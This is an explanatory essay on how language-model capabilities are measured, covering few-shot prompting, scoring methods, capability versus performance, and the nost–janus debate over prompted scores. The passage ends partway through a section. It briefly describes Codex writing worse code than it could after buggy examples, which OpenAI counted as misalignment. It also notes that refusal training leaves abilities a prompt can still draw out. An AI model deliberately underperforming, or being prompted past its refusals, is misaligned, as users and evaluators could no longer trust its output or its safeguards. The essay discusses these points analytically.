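# Ecological and Benchmark Methods for Finding Out What a Language Model Can Do, and the Limits of Few-Shot Evaluation

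## How language models are tested by prompting, and two meanings of "ecological"

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser) all run on one. Developers, customers and regulators want to know what a model can do. The usual way to find out is to run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and count the right answers. Researchers put each question in the model's prompt, the text it receives as input, often after a few solved examples of the same kind. They have argued since at least 2021 over how much this count shows about the model's ability.

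### From next-token prediction to a finished model

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), describes the core of the model as a function that turns a list of tokens into a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A further step converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks a token. The program adds that token to the input and runs the function again, producing text one token at a time.

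Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside this function. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens for one recent model, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The result of pre-training is a base model, which continues documents. If someone types in a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer, but it may also be more questions, since the training text includes exam papers.

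Nearly every model that the public uses has had further training. In fine-tuning, developers continue to adjust the weights on examples of a task, each pairing an input with the desired output. Fine-tuning on instructions and good replies produces a model that answers an exam question instead of continuing the text of the exam. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from example outputs. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Enough reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produces a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before giving a final answer.

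Prompting a language model doesn't change its weights, so the model computes the same function afterwards, whatever the prompt contains. Researchers call any improvement that comes from material in the prompt "in-context learning", though the term implies less than it seems to.

### The few-shot test

Here is one question in the three standard forms.

```
Zero-shot:
Translate English to French.
bread =>

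One-shot:
Translate English to French.
apple => pomme
bread =>

Few-shot:
Translate English to French.
apple => pomme
window => fenêtre
horse => cheval
bread =>
```

The "shots" are the solved lines, and the right continuation of each prompt is "pain". Given the zero-shot version, a base model could reasonably continue with more words to translate, as on a page of homework. The few-shot version makes that much less likely.

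The format became standard with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights from the American company OpenAI. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets under all three conditions, keeping its weights fixed throughout. For each test question in the few-shot condition, they drew K solved examples at random from the task's training set, separated them with one or two line breaks, put the unsolved question last and let the model continue the text. K was typically between 10 and 100, because that was how many examples fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Larger values of K were usually but not always better, so when a dataset had a separate development set, they tried a few values there and used the best one for the actual test. For some tasks they also added a written instruction.

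On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that the model had to answer from memory, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot condition. The best fine-tuned model working from memory alone had scored 60.5%. On Natural Questions, another question set, GPT-3 scored 14.6%, 23.0% and 29.9% in the same three conditions, while a fine-tuned model scored 36.6%.

On LAMBADA, a dataset that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3's score fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues point out that an ordinary prompt doesn't indicate that the passage ends after exactly one more word, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Their few-shot prompts presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, and the completed examples showed that each answer was a single word. Some of the ten-point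 gain over the score with no examples therefore probably came from clarifying the task. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or recognizes one from its training, and later experiments investigated this.

Before GPT-3, researchers normally fine-tuned a model on each benchmark's training set and then tested it. Brown and colleagues objected that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for every new task, which are hard to collect for something like critiquing a short story. They also objected that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it, so that a score nominally at human level overstates how well the model does the underlying task. People can do most language tasks after a brief instruction or a couple of examples, and Brown and colleagues wanted models that could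 do the same. Prompting is also much easier than fine-tuning, because the same weights can be used for every test. By 2024, Harding and Sharadin called few-shot prompting ubiquitous in model evaluation.

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work. They compared a prompted GPT-3 with smaller, fine-tuned models, so their results cannot show how much better GPT-3 would have done with training on each task.

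### Two ways to score an answer

Once the prompt is ready, the tester can mark the model's response in either of two ways.

For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues never had GPT-3 write an answer. They computed how probable the model made each option as a continuation of the prompt and counted the most probable one as its choice. Length is a nuisance here. Suppose the right option is three tokens long and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.3, while a wrong option is a single token with a probability of 0.1. Multiplied out, the right option gets 0.027 and loses. Compared per token, it gets 0.3 and wins. Brown and colleagues therefore used the per-token figure on most tasks. On three datasets they used a ratio instead:

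P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the option after a generic cue without the question. Dividing by it corrects for phrases that are common regardless of the question. The ratio was chosen for those three datasets because it gave higher scores on development data.

The alternative is to let the model write and then check the text. Brown and colleagues did this for open questions and translation, checking whether the text exactly matched a reference answer or measuring how much their wording overlapped. Checking is more elaborate in 2026. In *No Second Run* (2026), for instance, a program checks mathematical answers and the benchmark's own test cases check generated code.

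When a tester compares probabilities, the model doesn't have to answer in a particular format, but it also can't work through the problem before answering. This method also requires access to the probabilities. DeepSeek's researchers ran a related test that measures how much probability a model gives to a body of real text. They used it mainly on their own base models, because they could not run it through the online interfaces that other companies use to sell access to their models. Any model can give written answers, but a marking program can fail a correct one for trivial reasons. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, appeared to have got worse at coding between updates because it had changed how it laid out the code.

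The prompting method can change a model's score substantially. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, tests a range of base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. It reports scores for a plain form, a form with five solved examples, and a "cloze" form, in which the tester typically hides the lettered options and compares the probabilities of the full answers. One model scored 77.4% on the plain form, 71.9% with five examples and 49.2% on the cloze form. Another scored 74.6%, 76.7% and 48.0%. Adding the five examples lowered the first model's score by more than five points and raised the second's by about two, which reversed their order.

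### Capability and performance

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the gap between an ability and a test result with a man called Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he is distracted or the room is badly lit, he will get some of them wrong, but nobody would conclude that he had lost the ability. His performance, meaning what he did on that occasion, was poor, but his capability, meaning what he can do under suitable conditions, had not changed. For a language model, the prompt is one of those conditions. The model's score changes with the prompt's wording, the number of examples and the sampling rule, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show a capability it has.

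A test can also overstate Kevin's ability. He may have seen these vases before, with their labels, and remember them. Or he may only be picking out the battered vases, which in this collection happen to be the fakes. In either case, his high score would be poor evidence that he can detect forgeries. So an evaluator needs some reason, beyond the score, to think that the conditions were good and that no shortcut was available.

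Harding and Sharadin settle on a definition that says, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The definition depends heavily on what "tried" means. Kevin tries because someone is paying him, or because he likes vases, but it is much less obvious what trying would mean for a program that continues text.

### Two meanings of "ecological"

The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, borrowed an idea from animal experiments. To find out whether an animal has some ability, "we put food (or reward) at the end of the maze," which gives a mouse a reason to use whatever sense of direction it has. Prompting a base model provides no comparable incentive for correct answers, because its training rewarded predicting how a text would continue, and plenty of texts continue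 with mistakes. The remedy is an optimization process that rewards the ability directly. A researcher can fine-tune the model on the task, or build it into a reinforcement-learning agent that earns more reward when it uses the ability. Nost thought a standard term for this probably existed but didn't know it, and so made up the term "ecological evaluation".

Psychologists had been using "ecological" for decades to mean something else. Egon Brunswik introduced "ecological validity" in the 1940s as the name for a correlation, not for how lifelike an experiment is. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains the idea with an observer who has to judge a stranger's age from cues such as grey hair or a stoop. The correlation between a cue and people's real ages is that cue's ecological validity. How heavily the observer relies on the cue is a separate correlation, which Brunswik called cue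 utilization.

The modern meaning comes from a different idea of Brunswik's, representative design. *Keep it real* describes his complaint that psychologists kept a "double standard" by sampling their subjects so that they could generalize to a population, but not doing the same for their stimuli and tasks. Brunswik wanted them to sample situations too. Later writers conflated the two ideas, as *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) recounts, and "ecological validity" became the usual name for how well an experiment matches life outside the laboratory. *Ecological Validity*, an encyclopedia entry by Schmuckler (2026), defines it similarly and recommends judging it separately for the setting, the stimuli and the responses recorded.

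Those dimensions carry over easily to a multiple-choice exam for language models. The stimuli are self-contained questions with the answer printed among the options, the response is a letter, and the setting contains no documents to consult and nobody to ask what a question means. A bookkeeper asking a chatbot about a disputed invoice is in a very different situation. Harding and Sharadin define the requirement by deployment, so if a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain plenty of them. Holleman and colleagues would go further and have researchers name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". That seems right for language models, because people use them in such different ways that no single test could resemble every use.

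A test can be ecological in one sense but not the other. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on ten thousand four-option exam questions and then tests it on a thousand new ones. In nost's sense the test is ecological, because the training rewarded exactly the ability that the test measures. In the psychologists' sense it is no more ecological than it was before the fine-tuning, because it still consists of exam questions. If the researcher instead watches office workers use a chatbot on their own correspondence, the ecological validity is high, but nothing in the test rewards the model for using any particular ability. "Naturalistic" is a clearer word for this second kind of test. A test that is ecological in either sense can still lack what psychologists call construct validity, which means that it doesn't measure the ability it claims to measure.

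### Where few-shot prompts survive in 2026

Few-shot prompts are now used mainly with base models, which have not been specifically trained to follow instructions, so the examples take the place of instructions. The table of base-model results in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the number of shots for each benchmark: five for MMLU, eight for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, 25 for the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, and none for the programming exercises of HumanEval. These numbers are conventions and can change between reports. For AGIEval, another of these benchmarks, DeepSeek's researchers used no examples in this report and three to five in the later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The same two base models each scored 1.3 points higher the second time, though other details of the set-up may also have changed.

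The DeepSeek-V4 report tests the finished model without solved examples. For most mathematics problems, the prompt is the question plus a request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. In its most thorough mode, the model has room for 384,000 tokens. For programming tasks, it gets a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps. *No Second Run* allows 262,144 tokens of output on competition mathematics, which is 128 times GPT-3's entire context window, and averages accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem. Many of these models have also been trained with reinforcement learning on problems much like the ones in the test.

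In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis requires clear instructions "without examples or demonstrations", because it considers this suited to modern instruction-tuned and chat models. In June 2026 the firm announced a shift in its index toward "agentic workloads" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One of the most heavily weighted parts of the current index consists of 91 tasks from simulated business projects that each last several weeks. The model works through the project's files for up to 500 turns and submits finished documents.

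Base models cannot easily take tests like that, because the software around an agent assumes a model that follows instructions and calls tools in a set format. Fine-tuning would fix this, but it would also change the model under test. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use a method that borrows from few-shot prompting. They give the base model the opening steps of an instruction-tuned model's attempt, after checking that these steps do not reveal the solution, and the base model continues from there. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks in real software projects, six base models solved between 7% and 38% of the problems on a single attempt. Qwen3.5-9B went from 22% to 33% when Qin and colleagues changed the agent program but not the model's weights. Qwen3-30B solved 24% of the problems at least once in eight attempts,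 but solved none of them all eight times. Whether it "can" solve that 24% depends on how reliably a model must solve a problem for the word to apply.

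## The argument that a prompted score is not a measure of ability

Nost came up with the mouse in the maze during an argument about scaling language models. Developers had found that larger models, trained on more text with more computing power, predict text better, and that the improvement is regular enough to extrapolate. Some people expected this trend alone to lead to machines with most human abilities. Gwern, in *scaling hypothesis*, pointed to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams from prompts alone. Nost agreed that prediction would keep improving and that a perfect predictor of human writing would need a large share of human abilities, but disagreed about how fast progress would be. The case for rapid progress relied on GPT-3 being meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and the people making it had measured that difference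 mostly by prompting.

### Good predictions and wrong answers

A base model learns to predict documents written by people with very different levels of knowledge. If a pupil has already got two subtractions wrong on a homework page by forgetting to borrow, the most likely third answer is also wrong. A model that can both subtract and recognize the pupil's mistake will predict that answer better than a model that can only subtract. Nost describes much of language modelling as figuring out which abilities are out of place at a given point in a text. So when a base model gets a prompted question wrong, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may resemble text in which people make mistakes.

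A language model can be very good at predicting text and still be poor at answering questions. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence had people guess the next token in internet text and found that models did much better. Models were therefore already better than people at the task they are pre-trained on while GPT-3 was getting most of the Natural Questions wrong.

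In July 2021, the month nost drafted the post, OpenAI published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, a family of models for writing programs. OpenAI's researchers took 30 problems from HumanEval, the set of programming exercises, and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. They then tested Codex on all 158 problems after three correct solutions to other problems, after three buggy ones, and with no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

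Codex had the same weights in every condition, so it could write better code than it wrote after buggy examples. The researchers considered that the buggy prompts might have been unusual enough to disrupt the model's output. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because the training code came from GitHub, which contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen common kinds of bug. The gap also grew with model size, which fits the prediction account better, since larger models are usually less affected by unusual input.

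### How scores can be too low and still grow too fast

A prompt has to show the model which task the tester wants done, as well as pose the question. Researchers call the first part task specification. When it fails, the model continues the text in some other way and scores nothing, even if it could have done the task. Putting food at the end of a maze avoids this problem, because the animal learns what to do from the reward. Because prompts can fail in this way, nost thought that prompting vastly underestimates what a model can do.

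Larger models are also better at guessing which task a prompt is about. When a larger model scores higher, part of the gain may come from better guessing, but readers tend to attribute all of it to greater ability at the task itself.

An invented example, for illustration only, shows how much this could matter. Let u be the share of test items that a model reads as intended and s its success rate on those items, and suppose that it gets nothing right when it misreads one. Then:

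score = u × s

A small model with u = 0.5 and s = 0.6 scores 0.30, and a larger one with u = 0.95 and the same s scores 0.57. The score nearly doubles even though ability is the same. Both scores are below the true success rate of 0.6, but the smaller model's is much further below it. Prompting can therefore understate every model's ability and still exaggerate the growth from one model to the next.

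Multiple-choice questions reduce the effect, because a model that misreads a four-option question still picks the right letter about a quarter of the time. With these lucky guesses included, the two models score 0.425 and 0.583. The example also assumes that s stays constant as u rises, though the extra items the larger model reads correctly could easily be harder than the rest.

The score alone can't separate the two quantities. A result of 0.57 also fits a model that attempts the intended task on only 60% of the items and gets 95% of those right. The tester can tell these cases apart only by looking at the failures and counting how many were attempts at the task, as the blogger janus did with French translation.

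### The prompt and the person who writes it

In a long reply under the post, janus gave an example of how much a score can depend on the prompt's wording. GPT-3 had to sort lists of five whole numbers. It got 28% right with a plain description of the task and no examples, and 50% right with ten solved examples. When janus dropped the examples and wrote the prompt as documentation for a Python function, GPT-3 got 76% right, although the prompt added no information about how to sort.

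If the Python prompt conveyed the task every time, then s is 0.76, and the plain description conveyed it only 37% of the time. But the model may have recognized the task under all three prompts and sorted better in a setting that looked like code. Janus wasn't sure whether the different prompts triggered different procedures or a damaged version of the same one.

Someone testing GPT-3 with the first reasonable prompt that came to mind could have reported any of these figures. A tester can try many prompts and keep the best, but writing each one draws on the tester's knowledge of language and the task, so the final score partly reflects that knowledge. Nost called the thing under test a "(human + machine) super-system". The tester's contribution matters little to a customer who will have a person writing prompts anyway, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the model would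 contribute inside an automatic system, where a program with no knowledge of language might have to find the prompts. It can also distort comparisons between models, because researchers may spend weeks improving prompts for the newest model and an afternoon on the old one.

### Training can also miss an ability

One commenter objected that nost's remedy, a test that trains the model, could also understate its ability, because reinforcement learning or fine-tuning might fail to reach an ability the model has. Nost agreed that such a test gives only a lower bound, but thought this true of every test of ability, including an ordinary maths exam. Unlike prompting, training includes an optimization process that can find an unused ability if using it would raise the reward. A model with fixed weights and a poor prompt will go on failing in the same way however many questions the tester asks.

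This reply is right about the incentive, but the optimizer may still fail. If the tester rewards only complete solutions and the model never produces one during reinforcement learning, there are no successful attempts to strengthen. Fine-tuning on examples can fail in a different way, because the model may learn something narrower than the tester intended.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a case of this. Models often learn to notice and fix their own mistakes through reinforcement learning, and the researchers wanted to teach this skill with less computation. They inserted artificial errors into worked solutions, added a correction after each one, and trained a model to produce the corrections. The model learned to fix the inserted errors reliably but not the errors it made itself, even though the artificial errors covered the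 same general range. A tester who had tried only this method might have concluded that the model could not learn to correct itself.

In nost's defence, the training never rewarded the model for fixing its own errors, so it rewarded a slightly different task from the one in question. But this mismatch is an easy mistake to make when designing a test, and the researchers noticed it only because they also checked the model on its own errors. A failure after training is better evidence of inability than a failure after one prompt, but its strength still depends on whether the training rewarded the right behaviour and had a realistic chance of finding it.

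### What hands-on use can teach

Janus agreed with most of the criticism of benchmarks, calling almost all of them really bad and most of them actively misleading, but thought nost had been too hard on informal use. In janus's experience, people who had spent a lot of time with GPT-3 understood its abilities and flaws much better than researchers who had only read papers about it. Janus even said that nobody could understand GPT-3 without using it.

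Using a model for a long time helps reveal rare mistakes. Nost observed that a given type of mistake may turn up only once in 200 samples. Someone who reads 50 samples has a 78% chance of never seeing it, and will probably take the model's success for granted. Hands-on use also suggests things to test. The list-sorting result came from that sort of tinkering, and a benchmark with one fixed prompt would have missed it.

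Nost's own case shows the limits of this approach. By the time of the post, nost had used each new large model almost as soon as it appeared and had read tens of thousands of samples. Nost's chatbot on the blogging site Tumblr had written 80,138 posts. Nost still came away with the impression that larger models only made sense for longer before breaking down, and made a forecast that proved badly wrong. Janus, another heavy user, expected sudden jumps in ability. Carlini describes a similar misjudgment in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. While studying language models between about 2018 and 2021, he regarded them as fun toys with no practical use. He now says that he was "clearly and obviously wrong".

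Extensive experience with the same models therefore led to opposite expectations. Such experience seems useful for discovering how a particular model behaves, but much less useful for predicting what the next one will do. Nost had warned that impressions such as whether a sample "feels smart" are prone to bias.

### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin make the difference between failing at a task and not attempting it, which the argument has so far treated intuitively, part of their definition of ability. They start from an old idea in philosophy, that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. They say a language model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the task's questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the output is a success.

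"Trying" here means that one explanation of the output predicts what the model would do in other cases better than the alternatives do. It implies no will or desire. To check this, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the prompt in ways that matter to the task, which should change the output, and in ways that don't, which should leave it the same.

Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, while writing "plus" instead of the symbol should not. Now suppose the prompt first instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question. The model will still answer correctly, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it is probably repeating a number. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57 by chance, but rewording the question is likely to change the answer. A correct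 answer under either instruction is not evidence that the model can add.

A tester following this procedure runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the check, and calculates the success rate among the rest. In the earlier illustration, this means estimating s under the best available conditions and leaving out u. By this standard, the two invented models have the same ability, despite their scores of 0.30 and 0.57. The definition also separates two techniques that raise scores. Harding and Sharadin say that solved examples in a prompt help mainly by getting the model to attempt the right task, which raises u. Asking the model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting the task, which raises s.

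Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits to this check. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant changes to test with. If the tester discards nine outputs in ten, the success rate on the remainder is weak evidence about the ability in general. Behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish two processes that give the same outputs in every condition, so deciding between them may require looking at the computation inside the model.

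### Background conditions and fair comparisons

The definition allows a tester to vary the background conditions but not the model, so the boundary between them matters. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights. Everything else is a background condition, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the sampling rule, the prompt, any hidden instructions a company inserts before the user's message, and any filter that blocks certain outputs. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If the software around the model becomes very elaborate, they think it may make more sense to treat the whole system as a new model.

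On this view, for instance, a model behind a perfect filter still has the ability to write malware, though the filtered product does not. A regulator may care about the abilities of either the model or the product. For a product with fixed software, the relevant ability is what the model can do under conditions its users can bring about, and users may control only the wording of the prompt.

The definition also complicates comparisons between models. Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model and hinder another, just as a dim room is a bigger handicap for a person with poor eyesight. Harding and Sharadin argue that testers should find the best conditions for each model. They contrast this with HELM, a 2022 evaluation framework whose creators kept the prompts the same and treated prompting as part of the user's behaviour. In the *Think Twice* example,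 where adding five solved examples reversed the order of two base models, the model that the examples hurt comes out slightly ahead when each model is judged by its best result.

This rule can be abused, because the highest-scoring prompt would contain the answer. The requirement that the output be directed at the task rules out such prompts in principle, since a model that copies an answer from its prompt would copy a wrong one too. Deciding when to stop searching is harder, because there is always another prompt to try. A company also has more reason to keep searching when testing its own model than when testing a competitor's.

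### OpenAI's working definition

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, defines a model as "capable" of a task if it has the capacity for it, even if that capacity is latent. The paper treats either of two kinds of evidence as sufficient. One is that somebody can get the model to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, by editing the model's internals, or by another technique that draws on existing abilities without adding new ones. The other is that the model can do a second task that requires the first.

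In practice, it is hard to infer that a model can do one task from its success at another. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs rarely knows that the second task requires the first, because the model may have done the second some other way. A correct total at the bottom of a bill suggests that the model added up the items, but the model may have seen the same bill before.

Fine-tuning raises a different difficulty, because the training may add an ability instead of drawing on one the model already had. Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a second model, but they accept it as indirect evidence about the first if it took very little computation. They suggest that the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes a small programming model that was fine-tuned on fewer than 200 million tokens of short Python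 exercises using only basic libraries. Afterwards the model was also much better at tasks that used other libraries. Since the exercises didn't contain those libraries, the paper suggests that fine-tuning helped the model reorganize knowledge from pre-training. The evidence on this point is a comparison of selected outputs, which is suggestive but far from a controlled measurement.

OpenAI's definition lists only sufficient conditions, so it can establish that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. Harding and Sharadin's definition covers both cases. OpenAI's researchers, however, made a distinction that the simple u in the illustration leaves out. They counted a model as misaligned if it gave a worse output than it could have given and was also capable of telling which output the user wanted. A base model that takes a question for the start of a list has misread the task. Codex,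 by contrast, was instructed to write correct code. The researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would have enabled it to detect that instruction, yet it still wrote more bugs after buggy examples.

### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

To claim that a model can do something is to claim that there are conditions under which it succeeds. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to support the claim, while failure rules out only the conditions tried, and there are always others. Nost made the same point with a maths exam. A student who knows the material may easily fail because of some upset at home, but a student who doesn't know it would need extraordinary luck to guess every answer. With 20 questions and four options each, the chance is about one in 1.1 trillion.

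A language model's failures are especially hard to interpret. A student who gets half the questions wrong usually either didn't know half the material or lost concentration. Nost listed some stranger possibilities for a model. It might fail when a question says "solve for X" and succeed when the same question says "find X". Or it might make one mistake and then repeat it throughout, because a student with that misunderstanding would do the same.

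But luck is only one way to succeed without the ability, and for language models it is the least serious concern. The model may also have seen the answers. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning. A high score on that set would show very little about causal reasoning. Adding questions makes a lucky run less likely, but it doesn't help if the model has memorized those answers too.

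A model may also use a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin describe a study that tested whether BERT, an earlier language model, could judge if one sentence follows from another. BERT had scored well largely by using simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When the researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer, its performance fell.

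Models can even score higher by using shortcuts than by reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones on six benchmarks. On LogiQA2, which is meant to test logical reasoning, the ordinary models scored 58.4% and the reasoning models 54.1%. The researchers think the ordinary models did better because they used shortcuts more, and they describe the benchmark as a pattern-matching task. Ranking models by their LogiQA2 scores would therefore favor the ones that reason less.

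Success is strong evidence of an ability only once the tester has made memory and shortcuts unlikely explanations, usually by writing new items on which they would fail. The list-sorting result would have benefited from such a check. Janus took the 76% as proof that GPT-3 had learned how to sort lists of that kind. Nost suspected that it was drawing on compressed memories of programming tutorials, which often show a short list before and after sorting, and had no general idea that lists can be any length. Testing longer lists would help to decide between these explanations, but failure would not be conclusive, because a model may have a sound procedure that becomes unreliable over many steps.

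### What reinforcement learning has changed

Nost was writing about models whose only training was to predict text. Before release, most models now also go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, which is something like nost's maze. This weakens the claim that a model has no incentive to be right. It should also make scores exaggerate growth less. Once every model in a comparison interprets nearly every question as intended, u is close to 1 for all of them, and differences in score mostly reflect s.

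*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models still continue their own mistakes. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models without step-by-step reasoning were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse with more errors.

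Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text. They also note that the software removes a reasoning model's earlier working from the conversation, so the model may be starting afresh each time. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain the result.

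Mistakes in a prompt can still make a model perform much worse. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. They report that performance fell by 38% on problems about geometric shapes and 40% on coding. These results conflict less with the Qwen3 findings than they seem to, because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and the researchers limited Gemini to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The wrong answers were also answers to the same question the model was being asked, whereas the models in Sinha and colleagues' study could ignore the old totals and work out the new one from the dictionary and the list of words.

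Nam and colleagues also trained small models with reinforcement learning to see what would improve their performance under bad contexts. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers did not fix this. Adding made-up mistakes to the training conversations improved performance under bad contexts by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary training. As with the inserted errors in worked solutions, what the models learned depended on the situations in which they were rewarded.

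The old problem also remains for tasks with no checkable answer, such as judging a short story, because it is much harder to reward a model for being right. Some training also deliberately makes models less likely to attempt a task. Developers use human ratings to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly leaves the ability in place, since a clever prompt or a little more fine-tuning can still draw it out. A model that refuses every question about explosives scores zero on a test of that knowledge whether or not it has it.

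Their definition has trouble when no prompt could ever get the model to attempt a harmful task. It seems natural to say that training has removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have long known of similar cases involving people, such as a dancer who becomes so nervous when she tries to dance that she can only flail about. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, this would mean having a reasonable probability of producing the necessary text.

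### The forecast that failed

Nost also predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with text but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities and would have little effect. They would fail less often, but their failures would make just as little sense. By the time the post came out in November 2021, nost no longer fully endorsed all of it and had added a note about early results from another project, in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

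The forecast was wrong. In 2026, the best base model that Qin and colleagues tested repaired 38% of a set of faults in real software projects, after receiving the opening steps of another model's attempt. Such repairs require finding the cause of a fault in unfamiliar code and writing a change that passes the project's tests, which is very different from anything in the GPT-3 paper. Current models also don't always break down after a mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that, on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from failures in their working two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models.

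Janus had identified one of the flaws in the forecast in 2021. Many tasks take a long series of steps, and one serious error can ruin the result. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues later expressed the same relationship as a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error (s here is the chance of finishing the whole task):

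H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At p = 0.999, the length rises to about 693 steps. The formula is a simplification, since accuracy changed over the course of a task in the paper's own experiment, but it explains how steady improvement on short questions can produce a sudden change on long ones. The paper also tested how many numbers a model could look up and add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The largest models without step-by-step reasoning could not get past six, while GPT-5 managed 2,176.

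Nost had said that scaling mostly removes noise from abilities that smaller models already have. That may have described each small step fairly, but on a long task, removing the noise can turn near-certain failure into routine success. Nost replied that this argument was new to them and would matter only where the success rate per step was in the right range.

Qwen3.5-9B, which solved up to 33% of the same software problems, has about a twentieth as many weights as GPT-3. Better data and training methods must account for much of the difference, and a forecast based on size alone could not have included their effects.

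None of this refutes the argument about method, because the forecast did not follow from it. The claim that prompted scores mix several things together is compatible with any view of what later models will be able to do. Nost had made a similar point about GPT-3, writing that either it was far smarter than its few-shot results could show or its extra size had added very little, and that prompting could not show which. In the forecast, nost leaned toward the pessimistic answer, based on a reading of samples and a belief that abilities always grow gradually. Taken alone, the view that prompting underestimates models would have been a reason to expect more from GPT-3 and its successors.

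## Experiments on the worked examples in a prompt

Solved examples could help a model in two ways. They could show it which task the tester wants, which would raise u from the earlier illustration, the share of items the model reads as intended. They could also teach it something about how to do the task, in which case a few-shot score partly measures how well the model learns from its prompt. Since 2020, researchers have tried to separate these effects by removing the examples, giving them wrong labels, replacing the labels with meaningless symbols, and adding hundreds more.

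### The "meta-learning" claim

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of similar design, from 125 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion. Average scores on 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size when the prompt contained no examples, and rose faster when it contained a few. In one test the models had to remove random symbols from a word, and the larger models improved much more as the number of examples grew. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models might be "more proficient meta-learners".

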